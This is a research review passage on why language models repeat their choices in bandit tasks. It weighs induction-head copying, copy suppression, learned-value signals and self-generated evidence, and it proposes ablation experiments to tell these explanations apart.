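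Doan and colleagues found a more selective intervention in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between rounds of attention. Some neurons there become more active when text starts to repeat. Ablating 250 of them in the middle layers reduced loops and lowered scores on patterned sequences by at most 7 points, compared with 38 to 68 points for ablating 250 in the last layers. The middle-layer neurons are worth testing in a bandit too, since ablating them seems to do less harm to the ability to learn from examples.

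These neurons may not simply amplify what induction heads do. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that the neurons and heads tended to occur in the same layers in Gemma-2B but not in the Pythia and LLaMA models it examined. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) also reduced repetition by deactivating patterns of activity that it calls "repetition features". Since several kinds of intervention can stop a loop, success with one doesn't show that it removed the original cause.

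Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that different attention heads were involved in producing identical repeated text. They gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most likely next token, which led to loops in 82% of cases. They then prompted the models with only the looping phrase, written twice, and got the same loop.

In Pythia-1.4b, two heads promoted the repetition both after ordinary text and after the bare phrase. A third contributed strongly only after ordinary text, and a fourth only after the bare phrase. Mahaut and Franzon inferred these contributions by translating each head's output into token predictions, without ablating anything, so the evidence is correlational. The finding still matters for a bandit study because heads selected on random sequences may not be the ones that respond to a list of choices.

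### Heads that work against copying

After the bare repeated phrase, some heads in Pythia favoured tokens that would break the loop, and these heads grew in number and strength with each repetition. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained how one such head works in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

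The stickiness parameter κ in a fitted choice model would therefore measure the net effect of copying and suppression. If copying adds 3 log-odds and suppression subtracts 2, the fitted κ is about 1. Two language models could have the same κ but different strengths of copying and suppression, and a model with stronger suppression than copying would alternate. This might explain the alternation in Foster's letter task, though the models in that task reasoned before they answered.

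Suppression also doesn't depend on why the model predicts a token, so it would weaken the model's preference for a letter even when that preference comes from high past rewards. Ablating a suppressing head in a bandit task might therefore increase both repetition and sensitivity to reward.

### Whether learning needs the same heads

An ablation of induction heads would be easiest to interpret if the heads did nothing except copy. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) provide some support for this assumption. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples demonstrates, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

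Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm to accuracy on tasks learned from examples as ablating random heads, when the top 2% of function-vector heads were left intact. Without that exclusion, ablating induction heads had seemed to reduce accuracy more, but some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. Ablating function-vector heads remained harmful.

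Other studies found that induction heads matter more:

- *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports losses of up to 31.6% after ablating 1% of heads, but without protecting the function-vector heads.
- In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced the prediction of artificial sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.
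- *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated only the strongest induction head, with clear effects in some small models and weak ones in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer mattered as much or more.
- *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that both kinds of head help models use context, and that the balance depends on how researchers built the model.

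Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Continuing an artificial sequence requires retrieving something from the prompt, whereas many tasks with worked examples require a new answer that follows the same rule. A bandit task resembles both, because the answer is a letter that already appears in the log, but choosing the right letter requires comparing payoffs.

### Signals that resemble learned value

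The main rival explanation is that the model repeats a choice because it has learned a high value for it. Unlike the copying account, this one has been tested inside a language model as it made decisions. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a task with two choices per episode, of which only the second earned a reward. The model played 100 runs of 30 episodes each.

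A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. One such feature in Llama had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, a version of the prediction error that includes expected future rewards. Switching this feature off made Llama play worse and behave less like a reward learner. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make its choices less like a reward learner's.

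Demircan and colleagues also compared behavioural models by their negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A learning model that included future rewards scored 2,729, while a model that only repeated past actions scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. A repetition model with a freely fitted weight can always match chance by setting the weight to zero, so this one must have had a fixed or restricted strength, unless the score came from choices outside the fit. The study compared the two models as alternatives and didn't combine them, so the scores don't rule out a moderate tendency to repeat alongside learning.

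The same method could test the value account. If a model rarely leaves a losing option because it learns little from losses, the error feature should respond less to losses than to wins. If the feature responds equally to both and the model still stays with the losing option, something else is causing the repetition.

### Habits from training data, and choices as evidence

Schmied and colleagues link frequency bias to the "copycat" problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to predict an expert's next action. A driver's steering, for example, changes little from one moment to the next, so repeating the last action is usually a good prediction. The network may learn this shortcut instead of the driver's reasons for steering, and then keep repeating its own last action when it drives by itself.

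A model could learn a similar habit from text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A copying tendency might come from this pattern, and an induction head could be the circuit that carries it out, so the copycat and circuit accounts are compatible. If the copycat account is right, a model trained on logs in which players often switch should repeat less.

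In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues described a different problem, which may make Centaur prolong its own streaks. A model trained on other people's actions can treat a choice it made by chance as evidence that a competent player had a reason to make it.

Suppose one arm wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the model assumes that the player in the log knows which is better and picks it 80% of the time. Each choice of arm X then multiplies the odds that X is better by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each loss on X divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, one losing choice of X raises the probability that X is better to 0.57, when it should have fallen to 0.25. Ten losing choices in a row raise the probability to 0.95, even if the model made those choices itself.

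These accounts predict different responses to a rewritten history. The table shows what each account predicts will happen to a preference for the more frequent option.

| Explanation | Outcomes withheld | New name for the option on every line | Prompt says a coin toss made the choices | 20 choices against 10, compared with 2 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | Remains | Disappears | Remains | About the same |
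| Learned value | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Depends on the payoffs |
| Own choices as evidence | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Stronger |

The coin-toss condition is the most useful for distinguishing literal copying from treating earlier choices as evidence. The question-answering study described earlier already favours the evidence explanation, because models stopped preferring their first answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. A circuit that only copies text should repeat the answer under either attribution, unless changing the attribution also changed the words that the induction head matches.

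### An ablation experiment that could settle it

The most direct test is to ablate candidate heads during a bandit task, refit the hybrid model, and see whether stickiness falls while sensitivity to reward stays the same. This requires an open-weights model that clearly repeats its choices, such as the smallest Gemma2 model. A larger Gemma2 model would be a useful comparison.

Researchers can use two measurements to find candidate heads. The usual one is to give the model a random sequence twice and measure how much attention each head puts on the earlier copy of the token that should come next. The second should use the bandit prompts and record attention from the final position to earlier choice letters. Heads that score highly on both are the best candidates. Following Yin and Steinhardt, researchers should leave the strongest function-vector heads intact when ablating these candidates,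 then ablate the function-vector heads separately for comparison.

Replacing a head's output with its average is less disruptive than setting it to zero. The average must come from prompts in which X and Y are equally common, because if X is more common, the replacement itself will push the model towards X.

Ablating random heads from the same layers shows how much damage any ablation does. *Reading Without a Reader* compared its chosen head with 24 random ones, so its p-value could not fall below 1/25, or 0.04. A few hundred random sets would allow a much lower p-value. The feed-forward blocks in the same layers and the middle-layer repetition neurons need separate tests.

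The first measurements should use fixed histories, such as the twelve-line planet design from the previous section. In free play, an ablated model's history soon differs from the intact model's, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the ablation from the effect of the changed history. Complete runs and the refit come afterwards.

Suppose the intact model has a stickiness κ of 2 and an inverse temperature β of 5. The table gives some possible results, assuming the learning rates stay the same.

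| κ after ablation | β after ablation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | The heads produce much of the repetition |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | The ablation weakened all preferences, as a higher temperature would |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | The heads mainly help the model use rewards |
| 1.9 | 4.8 | The heads matter little, or other components compensated |

A fall in κ alone is therefore not enough. If the learning rates also change, β no longer measures reward sensitivity well by itself. The researcher can instead compare, on the same histories, how much a win and a loss change the log-odds of staying.

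Two further interventions would make a positive result more convincing. Increasing the output of the candidate heads should raise κ. Switching off a feature that tracks prediction errors should lower reward sensitivity and leave κ mostly unchanged. If each intervention affected only the parameter it targeted, general damage to the model would be an unlikely explanation.

Steering is another option. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) identified directions in a model's activity that predicted when it would switch to a new group of concepts during a word-retrieval task. Pushing the activity along these directions made switching more or less likely. Steering could also change how often a model switches in a bandit task, but it wouldn't show why the model had been repeating its choice.

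### Why the result could still mislead

The most serious problem is that learning from rewards may need the same operation as copying. To use the past rewards for X, the model must locate earlier instances of "choice=X" and retrieve what followed. An induction head does this, but here it would retrieve the reward instead of the letter. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes work in which researchers built induction heads into reinforcement-learning agents because the heads helped the agents learn from context with less data. Ablating such heads could therefore remove both perseveration and learning.

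A narrower intervention would help. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* includes a condition that blocks only a head's induction attention pattern and leaves the rest of the head working. In a bandit task, a researcher could block attention from the final position to earlier choice letters but allow attention to the rewards. Because each letter comes before its reward, the model should lose little information about payoffs. But the block might not stop all copying, because an earlier layer may already have copied the letter to the reward's position.

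Other components can also compensate for an ablation. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copied names in GPT-2 Small, later heads made up for part of the loss. Heads that suppress copying had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of this compensation. The same effect in a bandit task would make κ fall by less than the ablated heads normally contribute. Ablating the copying and suppressing heads separately and together would give a better estimate of the copying heads' contribution.

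The standard induction score may also miss some copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), some models trained with a penalty on the usual induction attention pattern still learned to repeat random sequences, by reading the information from neighbouring positions. So even if high-scoring heads don't cause the repetition, the model could still be copying by another route.

The role of copying might be easier to test in a model with a dedicated copying component. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes such models with 1.7 billion parameters. On a test with repeated random sequences, they copied better than ordinary models and had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15. Disabling the dedicated component during a bandit task would isolate the effect of copying much better than removing dozens of heads that may have other functions. This could show that copying can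 produce perseveration, but not that it does so in DeepSeek or Gemini, where copying is spread across many heads and learning may depend on it.
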